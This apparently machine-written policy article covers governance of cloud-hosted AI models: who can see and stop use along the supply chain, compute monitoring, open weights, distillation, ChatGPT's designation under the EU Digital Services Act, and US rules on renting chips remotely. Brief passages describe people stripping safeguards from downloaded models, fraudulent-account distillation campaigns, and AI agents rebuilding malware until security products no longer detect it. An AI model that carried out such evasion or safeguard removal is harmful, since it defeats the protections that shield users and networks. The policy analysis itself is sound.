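# Governance of cloud-hosted AI models and compute concentration in data centres

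## How a hosted AI model is run and who can switch it off

A hosted AI model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over a network. The user sends a request, called a prompt, and gets back text, code or an image, but never receives a copy of the model. Most people use the strongest models this way, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program computed from data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model. Companies that sell access to their best models therefore keep the weights in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips.

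Law and policy on these services depend on two questions. The first is whether governments should treat hosted models like other web services, such as email or search, or as a category of their own. The second is how compute concentration (the gathering of compute in few companies, sites or countries) affects who can oversee AI, use it and cut it off. Several companies usually stand between the user and the chip, and each can see and stop different things.

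### The path of a prompt

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company types a question into a claims tool. The software company that built the tool buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), resells other developers' models. The tool identifies the clerk by her account. It adds instructions she does not see, known as a system prompt, and sends the whole text to Bedrock's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model. A secret key in the request identifies the software company as the customer to bill, and AWS may never learn the clerk's name.

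Behind the API, a model server splits the text into short pieces called tokens and runs them through the model's weights on a group of chips, which produce the answer one token at a time. The server handles many customers' requests at once, which makes it a multi-tenant service, like webmail. Automated filters may check the input and the output. The API returns the answer to the tool, which displays it on the clerk's screen, and Bedrock bills the software company for the tokens. The chips are in a building that Amazon owns or rents, and the electricity comes from a utility or on-site generators.

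Anthropic, which made the model, takes no part in this process. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies each model developer's software into accounts that only Amazon operates, so the developer has no access to the logs, prompts or answers. If the software company had bought Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would have run the API and handled the traffic itself, on chips it owned or rented.

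| Layer | Who runs it | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | A software company, or the developer with its own chat app | The user's account, payment and conversation | A user, or the whole tool |
| Model sold directly | The developer | The customer's identity and payment, network addresses, prompts and answers | An account, a customer, or a model for everyone |
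| Model resold | A cloud company such as AWS | The customer's identity and payment, and content as far as the terms allow | A customer's use of one model or of the whole service, or a model for everyone |
| Rented chips | A compute provider, meaning a company that rents out computing power | The customer's identity and payment, chip-hours and power draw, but normally no code or data | A customer's account, but no single model within it |
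| Building | The site owner | The tenants, who enters, and the total power draw | A tenant, or the building |
| Electricity | A utility or an on-site generator | The power draw of the building | The building |

One company often holds several of these positions. Amazon, for example, resells models, rents out chips and owns data centres. As a reseller, it may suspend a customer's access to any model, or to Bedrock altogether, if the customer breaks the terms or does not answer questions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The developer keeps some power even where it does not see how customers use its model. AWS tells public-sector customers to check the developer's own use policy, which may restrict police work, surveillance or facial recognition, and some exceptions need the developer's approval. A developer can also ask the reseller to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did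 with two Claude models in June 2026 after a US government order.

Contracts largely determine who reads the prompts, and their terms can change within months even if the chips and the building stay the same. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days with human review. For earlier models the content had stayed with Amazon, and some customers had chosen Bedrock for that reason. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the content for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic makes review a condition of access, but Anthropic receives none of it. Customers whose settings forbid retention cannot use the model unless they qualify for an exemption. Claude Opus 4.8,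 an older model, has no such condition, and Amazon stores nothing from it.

The split between companies also leaves gaps in knowledge that no single company can fill. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see beyond its own contractual partners. For example, each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, often without the others' knowledge, so if the claims tool starts to treat one group of claimants worse, its maker cannot tell whether its own instructions, someone else's or the combination caused it, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise only when the parts interact in use. A company ordered to explain a harmful answer may therefore not know what caused it.

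### Renting chips and buying answers

A company that rents chips runs its own software on them, whether to train a new model, run an existing one or forecast the weather. The owner of the chips can see how heavily the machines are used but not the content of the work. A company that buys access to a finished model can only send prompts and receive answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers keep records, check customers and enforce rules on behalf of regulators, but its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. A rule about renting chips therefore does not automatically cover the sale of access to models, even where Amazon does both in the same building.

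Chip rental matters most for training, the stage in which a model learns its weights from a large dataset. In 2024, training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips in one place, linked by fast connections. The chips were busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanged little data with the internet. Inference, which means running the finished model, happens with every prompt. The compute it uses depends on how many copies of the model are running and how fast they answer. Stopping a training run prevents a new model from being completed, while stopping inference takes an existing model away from its users.

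Compute providers can learn a good deal about what a customer is doing without reading any code. Their billing records list the type of chip and the hours of use, which customers can hardly falsify, although they can give a false name or address. The chips' speed multiplied by the hours sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. Power draw and the traffic between machines give further clues. Heim and colleagues cite a program, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs, that recognised ten kinds of AI work with 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers who used power draw alone to identify other kinds of heavy computing came close to that. Heim and colleagues doubt that such results would carry over unchanged to a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high when each false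 alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise the work, though this would probably slow it down.

Stopping activity in the cloud is less precise than monitoring it. Compute providers routinely close accounts, but Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not pick out one dangerous model among a customer's jobs without inspecting the customer's code or data. A government that wants to stop one model without disrupting the customer's other work therefore has to go to whoever serves the model. A utility can cut power to a data centre, but this shuts down every tenant. The information authorities receive at that level is equally coarse. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy use and data traffic, but these figures don't show what any one customer runs.

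### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, notes that a host can fix a closed model for all users at once, whereas the developer of a downloadable model cannot recall the copies or make anyone install an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not reverse. Users can also disable the safeguards that come with the weights, and people have retrained text models for this purpose, producing thousands of altered versions.

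Developers also lose the monitoring that an API allows when people can download a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some partial substitutes, such as hidden marks in a model's output and fingerprints in the weights that help to trace altered versions to their source. Developers can also watch how people abuse comparable hosted models and infer what is happening with the downloaded ones.

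The loss of control also has benefits. Outside researchers could study the safety of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, because they had the weights. A downloaded copy also does not expire. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a launch date of 1 September 2026 for that hosted model, and AWS promises to keep it for only a year from then. After that, a business that has built on it may have to move.

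Some models are both hosted and downloadable. Amazon offers gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, where it can suspend a customer who misuses it, but the customer can take the same weights elsewhere. Large downloaded models still need many chips, so a compute provider may still see how many chip-hours a customer uses and close the account. How much control hosting gives a government therefore depends on how good the alternatives are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

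### Distillation

Developers can also copy abilities from a hosted model without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the dispute is about competitors who do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from three US security and law enforcement agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put the number of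 training queries linked to one of the six, Alibaba, at 151 million. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the US government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law.

The public evidence comes from a competitor of the accused companies and from the US government, and outsiders cannot check most of it. It is more useful as an account of what a host can observe. A single distillation prompt looks harmless, so Anthropic identified the campaigns by comparing accounts. It found shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. It could then ban accounts, but the resellers behind them opened new ones and spread the traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. The US agencies therefore advise developers, cloud companies and other resellers to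 share what they observe. They also advise developers to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, which would harm any honest customer mistaken for one.

### Three ways to regulate a hosted model

Lawmakers can apply existing web services law to hosted models, add duties to that law for services above a certain size, or create a separate legal category for hosted models.

The case for using existing law is that hosted AI models resemble other cloud services. A hosted model has accounts, bills and an API, uses the same internet protocols as other online services, and serves many customers from shared machines. Data protection, consumer and contract law already apply to it, and authorities already enforce them. A separate legal category would need a definition of which services it covers, which becomes harder to write as companies build models into ordinary office software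 and search engines.

Some existing rules fit hosted AI models badly. European law has long shielded web hosts from liability for what their customers store, on the ground that hosts are passive. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) doubted that a company whose model classifies, predicts and decides could count as passive. It also warned that if the shield did apply, a provider might lose it by looking for misuse, and so might prefer to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 eased that worry by providing that a host does not lose the protection merely because it carries out its own checks in good faith. The Act did not settle whether an answer written by the provider's model counts as a customer's content.

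Size thresholds are proportionate, since the companies that can do the most harm are few and rich, and everyone else is spared the paperwork. Heim and colleagues defend their own scheme on the grounds that it would affect only customers with very large workloads, and far fewer compute providers than there are banks under comparable duties. But it is hard to choose what to count. User numbers measure reach, so they miss a model with dangerous skills but few users. The amount of compute is a closer measure of capability, but a developer can split its work among several providers, much as some bank customers break up a payment to stay below the reporting limit.

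Those who want a separate category point to four differences. The provider's system generates the content, whereas a web host stores what others wrote. The model may have dangerous capabilities, such as skill in breaking into computers. Competitors can extract its abilities through ordinary queries. The model can also act on its own, and there is now a good deal of evidence of this. In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A court case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, is testing how far older law can deal with AI agents.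 *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as a case in which laws made for human conduct have to deal with breaches by AI agents after they happen.

Only one of the four differences, extraction through queries, depends on hosting. A downloaded model can also generate text, be dangerous and run as an agent. A legal category defined by hosting would cover the copies that are easiest to supervise and leave out the rest. This is a reason to attach duties about dangerous capability to the model, wherever it runs, and to enforce them through the hosted service. The EU's AI Act goes some way in this direction by spreading duties along the supply chain. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example, takes on the duties of its provider.

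### Concentration by company, by site and by country

How well such enforcement works depends on how many owners the authorities must deal with. Compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, owners can stop people from using, and both can count. Large data centres are also expensive and cheaper to run at scale, which favours a small number of owners. But "concentrated" can mean three different things, which do not always occur together.

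Compute is concentrated by company when a few firms control most of it or sell most of the access to it. A regulator then has only a few firms to supervise, but those firms gain power over customers who have no alternative provider. Some of the firms also compete with the AI developers they host.

Site concentration is how much compute is in one building or cluster of buildings. A company with a large market share may spread its chips over many sites, and several competitors may rent space in the same one. Site concentration makes inspection easier, but it also means that a fire, power cut or attack can take down many services at once, including services whose owners believed they had chosen different suppliers.

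Where compute is concentrated helps determine which country's law applies, but so does where the company running it has its headquarters. A government can act on a building in its territory, and it can also give orders to a company based there, wherever the company's machines are. When Anthropic was to store European customers' prompts, the security researcher Chris Farris warned, according to InfoQ, that US authorities could reach them under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data held by US companies. Amazon later became the custodian instead, but it is also a US company, so the change does not by itself remove the problem. If a customer lets Bedrock spread its work across regions, Amazon keeps the retained text in whichever region processed it, so the place of storage can also change from one request to the next.

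## ChatGPT as a search engine under EU platform law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive that status, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The legal basis is the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. To regulate a hosted model under this existing law for web services, the Commission had to treat a service that writes answers as one that searches the web. The law's size threshold determined how strict the duties would be.

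### Classes of service

Under Article 2(2), the Act covers only intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. Article 3, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, lists three kinds. A "mere conduit" transmits information, as an internet access provider does. A caching service makes temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores what its users provide, at their request. A host that also makes this material available to the public, such as a social network, is an online platform.

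Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject and search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The results may come "in any format". The lawmakers did not say which of the three kinds of intermediary a search engine is, and critics of the designation have used this gap.

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Companies count their own users and publish the figure every six months. The Commission then decides whether to designate the service.

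Under Article 3(q), a person counts as a search engine's user if they have entered a query and seen information "indexed and presented" in response. One web search a month through ChatGPT is enough to meet this test, but daily use without web search, such as for editing letters, is not. OpenAI therefore publishes a figure only for "ChatGPT search", meaning its online search features.

### From 11 million users to designation

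That figure grew quickly. Search Engine Land reported 41.3 million monthly users for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025) gives an average of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The designation was based on 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land (2026). The latest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

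The Commission took ten months to act after the user count first passed the threshold. In October 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models might fall under the Act, but "on a case-by-case basis", The News reported. In February 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that she hoped to finish in the first quarter (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). The Commission was still assessing the case when OpenAI published the 159 million figure on 27 April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). User numbers had been far above the threshold since October, so the delay probably had more to do with how to classify ChatGPT than with the count.

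ChatGPT joined only two other very large search engines, Google Search with 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million. PPC Land noted that the companies report these figures themselves, and that the Commission publishes them without endorsing their methods. The counting method matters little for a service with more than three times the threshold number of users. It mattered more in spring 2025, when OpenAI's count of search users was 3.7 million below the threshold. A count of everyone who used ChatGPT would probably have exceeded it.

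Published accounts differ on when the strict duties start. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land the end of December. The press release, as reprinted in the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, now gives January 2027. That fits the general rule on the Commission's website, which allows four months after designation, so the November date was wrong. As of early December 2026, ChatGPT is still subject only to the duties that apply to search engines of any size.

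### What OpenAI will have to do

OpenAI's central duty, under Article 34, is to assess how the design and operation of its service, including its algorithms, could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, or users' physical and mental well-being. It must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Laureline Lemoine of the consultancy AWO told Jahangir that this could delay new features in Europe. Under Article 35, OpenAI must then reduce the risks it finds, for instance by changing its algorithms or telling users more clearly how accurate the answers are.

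OpenAI writes the assessment itself, and independent auditors check its compliance once a year. OpenAI selects the auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The Commission's own investigations and researchers' access to data are the outside checks that don't depend on the company's choice.

Other duties are harder to apply to a chatbot. Article 38 requires a very large service that recommends content to offer at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to judge or predict things about someone. ChatGPT's memory carries details about the user from one conversation to the next. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks this counts as profiling and that letting users turn it off might satisfy the rule. But even with memory off, if a user mentions an illness, a job and a political opinion, ChatGPT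 will use all three in later answers in the same conversation. It is unclear whether Article 38 requires a version that ignores such details, which would be much less useful.

The advertising repository under Article 39 raises a similar problem. A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. The public repository must show the main criteria an advertiser used to target particular groups of people. Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that the hints describe conversations and not people, and wants the Commission to issue guidelines that require OpenAI to publish them. That distinction is weak, because an advertisement placed beside conversations about diabetes symptoms will mostly reach people worried about diabetes.

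Article 40 gives approved researchers a right to request data to study the risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures work. Any researcher may also collect what is publicly accessible on the service, even without approval. Much of a social network is public, but most ChatGPT conversations are visible only to the user and OpenAI, so approval matters more here. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, raised with Jahangir the question of whether access could extend to training data or even the model's weights, if researchers needed them to identify a risk. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using its access to examine whether the AI summaries in Google Search take readers away from news sites. In Germany, however, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight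 requests that the national regulator had received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reported.

The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, as published by the Council of the EU, the Commission can carry out inspections and demand documents, data and explanations of algorithms, wherever the company stores them. It can also demand information from other businesses that are likely to know about a suspected breach. That wording appears to cover a cloud company that runs OpenAI's models, so the Commission need not rely on OpenAI alone for evidence.

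The Commission's power to stop something takes much longer to have effect. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but investigations have typically taken 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. On the same timetable, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in August 2028. OpenAI would probably have replaced the models at issue several times by then. The Commission can order interim measures sooner if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to users. If a company does not remedy a breach, the Commission can start a procedure to block access to the service. The EU's Court of Justice can review all these decisions.

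Compliance is also expensive. Verfassungsblog cited two estimates of the cost to a single large platform: $150 million, from the research arm of a technology industry association, and €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. OpenAI can afford such sums, and a smaller competitor would owe nothing until it had 45 million users. That threshold reduces the risk that the rules protect incumbents, but a fast-growing firm could still face a large bill.

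### Does ChatGPT search all websites?

The Commission published only two sentences of reasoning, stating that ChatGPT answers prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, OpenAI did not dispute this description. Verfassungsblog noted that, as of February 2026, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

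Supporters of the designation interpret Article 3(j) according to what a service does. ChatGPT's search tool takes a query on any subject, searches the web and returns information with links. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that Google performs the same task and that only the presentation differs. Website owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results, but they can do the same with Google, which indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The words "in principle" in the article allow for such omissions. ChatGPT also relies partly on other companies' search indexes, but Article 3(j) does not require a search engine to own one.

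The phrase "in any format" is the best textual support for this reading. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite recital 119 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which describes how a search engine can be provided through a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. The recital shows what lawmakers thought at the time, but it isn't binding and belongs to a different law from the one the Commission applied.

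Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, gave Jahangir the opposing view. Barata doubted that ChatGPT was a conduit, a cache or a host, and therefore doubted that the Act covered it. Even if the Act did apply, Barata said, only some of ChatGPT's features were search in the strict sense, and the Commission would have to separate tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers.

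The first half of this objection applies to Google as well. An ordinary search engine is not obviously a conduit, a cache or a host either, yet the Act repeatedly names search engines and the Commission designated two of them in 2023. Lorente and Gardhouse address this by classing all search engines as hosts because they store their users' queries. Users do not ask for this storage, so the argument works only if the request is implied. On that reasoning, almost any online service that stores what its customers type would be a host. It is simpler to accept that lawmakers meant to include search engines and wrote an untidy definition.

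The second half of the argument is stronger, but writing its own answers does not by itself distinguish ChatGPT from a search engine. Google and Bing now place AI-written summaries above their links and are still search engines. The harder cases are requests that involve no search, such as drafting a contract or discussing a divorce.

### ChatGPT as a platform

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue for treating part of ChatGPT as an online platform. Paying users can build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. The makers provide this material, OpenAI stores it at their request, and the public can use it, much as with videos on YouTube. Ordinary conversations do not qualify because, although a user can share one by link, other people cannot browse a public collection of them.

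The argument is convincing for custom GPTs but has had no practical effect so far, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. OpenAI could also invoke the exception in Article 3(i) for minor features that merely accompany a main service.

Whether ChatGPT is also an online platform could matter for children. Article 28 forbids online platforms from showing ads based on profiling when they are reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor. PPC Land lists this ban among the rules that come with designation, but the article does not mention search engines. If ChatGPT is only a search engine, OpenAI must still assess the risks to minors, but the ban may not bind it. The Commission's word "hybrid" does not settle this, since its press release classifies ChatGPT only as a search engine.

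### Chat without search

Vermeulen and Lemoine welcome the designation but point out that most people do not experience ChatGPT through search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, which means it answers the rest from the model alone. Both accounts are compatible with the figure of 159.1 million search users, since a person who searches once a month counts as a user.

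Lorente and Gardhouse would count the rest as search too, by treating the model as a kind of index. They argue that training compresses much of the internet into the weights, and that the model retrieves facts from them when someone asks. They cite research in which simple mathematical operations on a model's internal state recovered some of these facts. But an index records where information is, and the weights generally don't. The argument would also classify a model running on a laptop with no internet connection as a search engine. It reads "searches of, in principle, all websites" too broadly.

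Vermeulen and Lemoine make a more promising argument. Article 34 also requires a company to assess the "related systems" of a designated service. There is a good case that ChatGPT's chat function is a related system, because the same model, safety filters and memory produce its answers whether or not it searches. The Commission has claimed the power to investigate such systems "where applicable". Earlier designations give the argument mixed support. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the ChatGPT decision does not appear to separate the service's functions, and neither did the Snapchat decision, although the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts.

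The risk assessment due in January will show how OpenAI interprets the rule. If the assessment covers only answers with web results, it will leave out many conversations about health, loneliness or self-harm, which are among the uses most likely to affect users' well-being.

### The AI Act's duties for models

The EU also regulates the model itself through the AI Act, which sets duties for general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. These duties apply regardless of how the model is hosted. They fall on the company that places the model on the EU market, whether through an API, as a download or inside its own product.

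Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

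These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, four weeks before it designated ChatGPT. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

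A model with few users can therefore fall under the strictest part of the AI Act because of the compute used to train it, and a popular search service can fall under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act even if it uses a small model or none. Helberger sees the designation as adding to the AI Act, because it gives researchers a right to data, which the AI Act does not, and extends scrutiny from the model to how people use it.

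The Digital Services Act and the AI Act also overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act covers models built into a designated search engine or platform. A company that manages risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI may therefore be able to use some of the same work to comply with both laws. A likely exception is the risk that a model helps people break into computer networks, since the Digital Services Act mainly concerns the spread of content and its effects on the public.

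### One model offered in three ways

If OpenAI trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk would apply whether it offered the model as ChatGPT with search, through an API to a bank, or as weights for anyone to download. The other duties would differ a good deal among these cases.

| Offer | Digital Services Act | Who can see how people use it | Main gap |
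|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with search | The strictest duties, from January 2027 | OpenAI, with access for auditors, the Commission and approved researchers | Chat without search may fall outside the risk assessment |
| API to a bank | None of the strictest duties, and possibly none at all | The bank, and OpenAI as far as the contract allows | The bank's customers do not count towards the 45 million |
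| Downloadable weights | Duties for the website that hosts the files, not for OpenAI as their author | Whoever runs a copy | Nobody can recall the copies |

The bank uses the API for an assistant that answers customers' questions from the bank's own documents. The assistant is not a search engine, because it does not search all websites, or a platform, because each answer goes to one customer. On Lorente and Gardhouse's reasoning, the API might be a hosting service if it stored the bank's prompts, which would bring some basic duties, such as providing a way to report illegal content. That argument would fail if the contract ruled out storage. The AI Act would still entitle the bank to information about the model. If the bank used the model to assess private customers' creditworthiness, the system would be high-risk under the Act and carry separate duties, which take effect later than those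 for models. Data protection law applies in all these cases.

Outside researchers would have no right under Article 40 to data about the bank's assistant, even though it runs on the same model as ChatGPT. The same is true of assistants run by other businesses that buy access to the model. A model could reach far more than 45 million people through hundreds of such assistants, even if each one stayed well below that threshold. OpenAI's published figure would not include these people because it covers only ChatGPT search.

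OpenAI publishes the downloadable weights as its own file and does not store them for a customer, so it is not acting as an intermediary. A website such as Hugging Face, which stores model files at the request of many developers and offers them to the public, is an online platform. It would have to deal with reports of illegal content, but it could see only the downloads, not what people did with the models afterwards.

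The AI Act exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so OpenAI would still have to test this model and assess its dangers, mostly before release. The Commission could later require OpenAI to withdraw the model, but this would not affect copies already downloaded. Someone who used such a copy to run a public chatbot with web search would be offering their own search engine. The strictest duties would apply to it only if it reached 45 million users and the Commission then designated it.

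## The US bill to control the renting of AI chips across borders

US export controls start with the hardware, while the EU's two laws bind companies that offer a model or a service built on one. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control such rentals, but the Senate has not voted on it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted some of these rentals under its existing powers.

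### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides which of these items need a licence, and for which countries and uses. Exporting an item means sending it out of the United States, reexporting means sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within the same foreign country. BIS requires a licence for all three for advanced AI chips if the buyer is headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to its own data centre in Malaysia.

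Technical knowledge can reach another country without a shipment, so the rules also cover its release. A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or sees controlled source code, for example by inspecting a machine or talking to an engineer. A release inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under this rule, a chip designer in California who shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague has exported them to China.

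BIS has long held that selling computing time is a service and involves no export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this view through three advisory opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity was not the exporter of what its customers produced and sent abroad. In 2011 it added that such a company needed no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data. In 2014 it found that people who use software on a server without downloading it do not receive an export. The 2014 opinion let the online software industry grow without treating every login as a possible export.

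In 2016, BIS added a rule for controlled data that companies store in the cloud. Sending the data abroad is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the password or key to the data, which could be a folder of chip designs. Giving someone abroad a password to use chips remotely was not an export.

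That distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep chip designs secret, because a customer who rents a chip learns nothing about how to make one. It makes much less sense if the aim is to limit how much AI a country can train, because a developer can use all of a rented chip's computing power over a network.

### Renting in third countries

Until November 2026, a Malaysian company that bought chips for its own data centre could sell computing time on them to a customer in Shanghai. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centre operators built businesses on such sales, choosing countries in Southeast Asia and the Middle East where US restrictions were lighter. The chips stayed where the licence rules allowed them, and only data crossed the border. Chinese firms could also rent chips inside the United States.

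The best available estimate of the size of this trade comes from *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It cites reports that Chinese firms could together be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI compute. That would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent in 2026, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all other sources. Even if the true figure is half as large, renting would still add almost a third to the compute Chinese developers get from other sources.

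Some rentals already carried legal risk. In 2025 BIS warned that providing advanced chips to train AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries (Baker McKenzie, 2026). These "catch-all" controls depend on the purpose of the work, which a cloud company normally cannot see, so companies had reason to be cautious but no clear rule to follow.

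### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to control where the chips themselves went. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule also added some model weights to the list of controlled technology, under the code 4E091. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, and exempted published weights.

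The control on weights covered copying a model abroad. Under BIS's view of cloud services, it would not have applied to a foreign customer who sent prompts to a model on a US server.

The rule never took effect in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations, which left it unclear whether parts that merely restated older guidance were still valid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on controls aimed at military-intelligence users, not on 4E091.

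### The House bill

The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The bill adds "remote access" to the exports, reexports and transfers that the president may control and license. Most parts of its definition are broad. The person gaining access must be a foreign person, of any nationality, and must use a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. Both places can be in the same country, so a foreign engineer in Boston who logs in to a server in Virginia fits the wording.

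The item can be anything under US export jurisdiction. This includes everything in the United States, US-made goods anywhere in the world, and many foreign products that contain US parts or depend on US technology. Chips were the reason for the bill, but the definition also covers ordinary office software.

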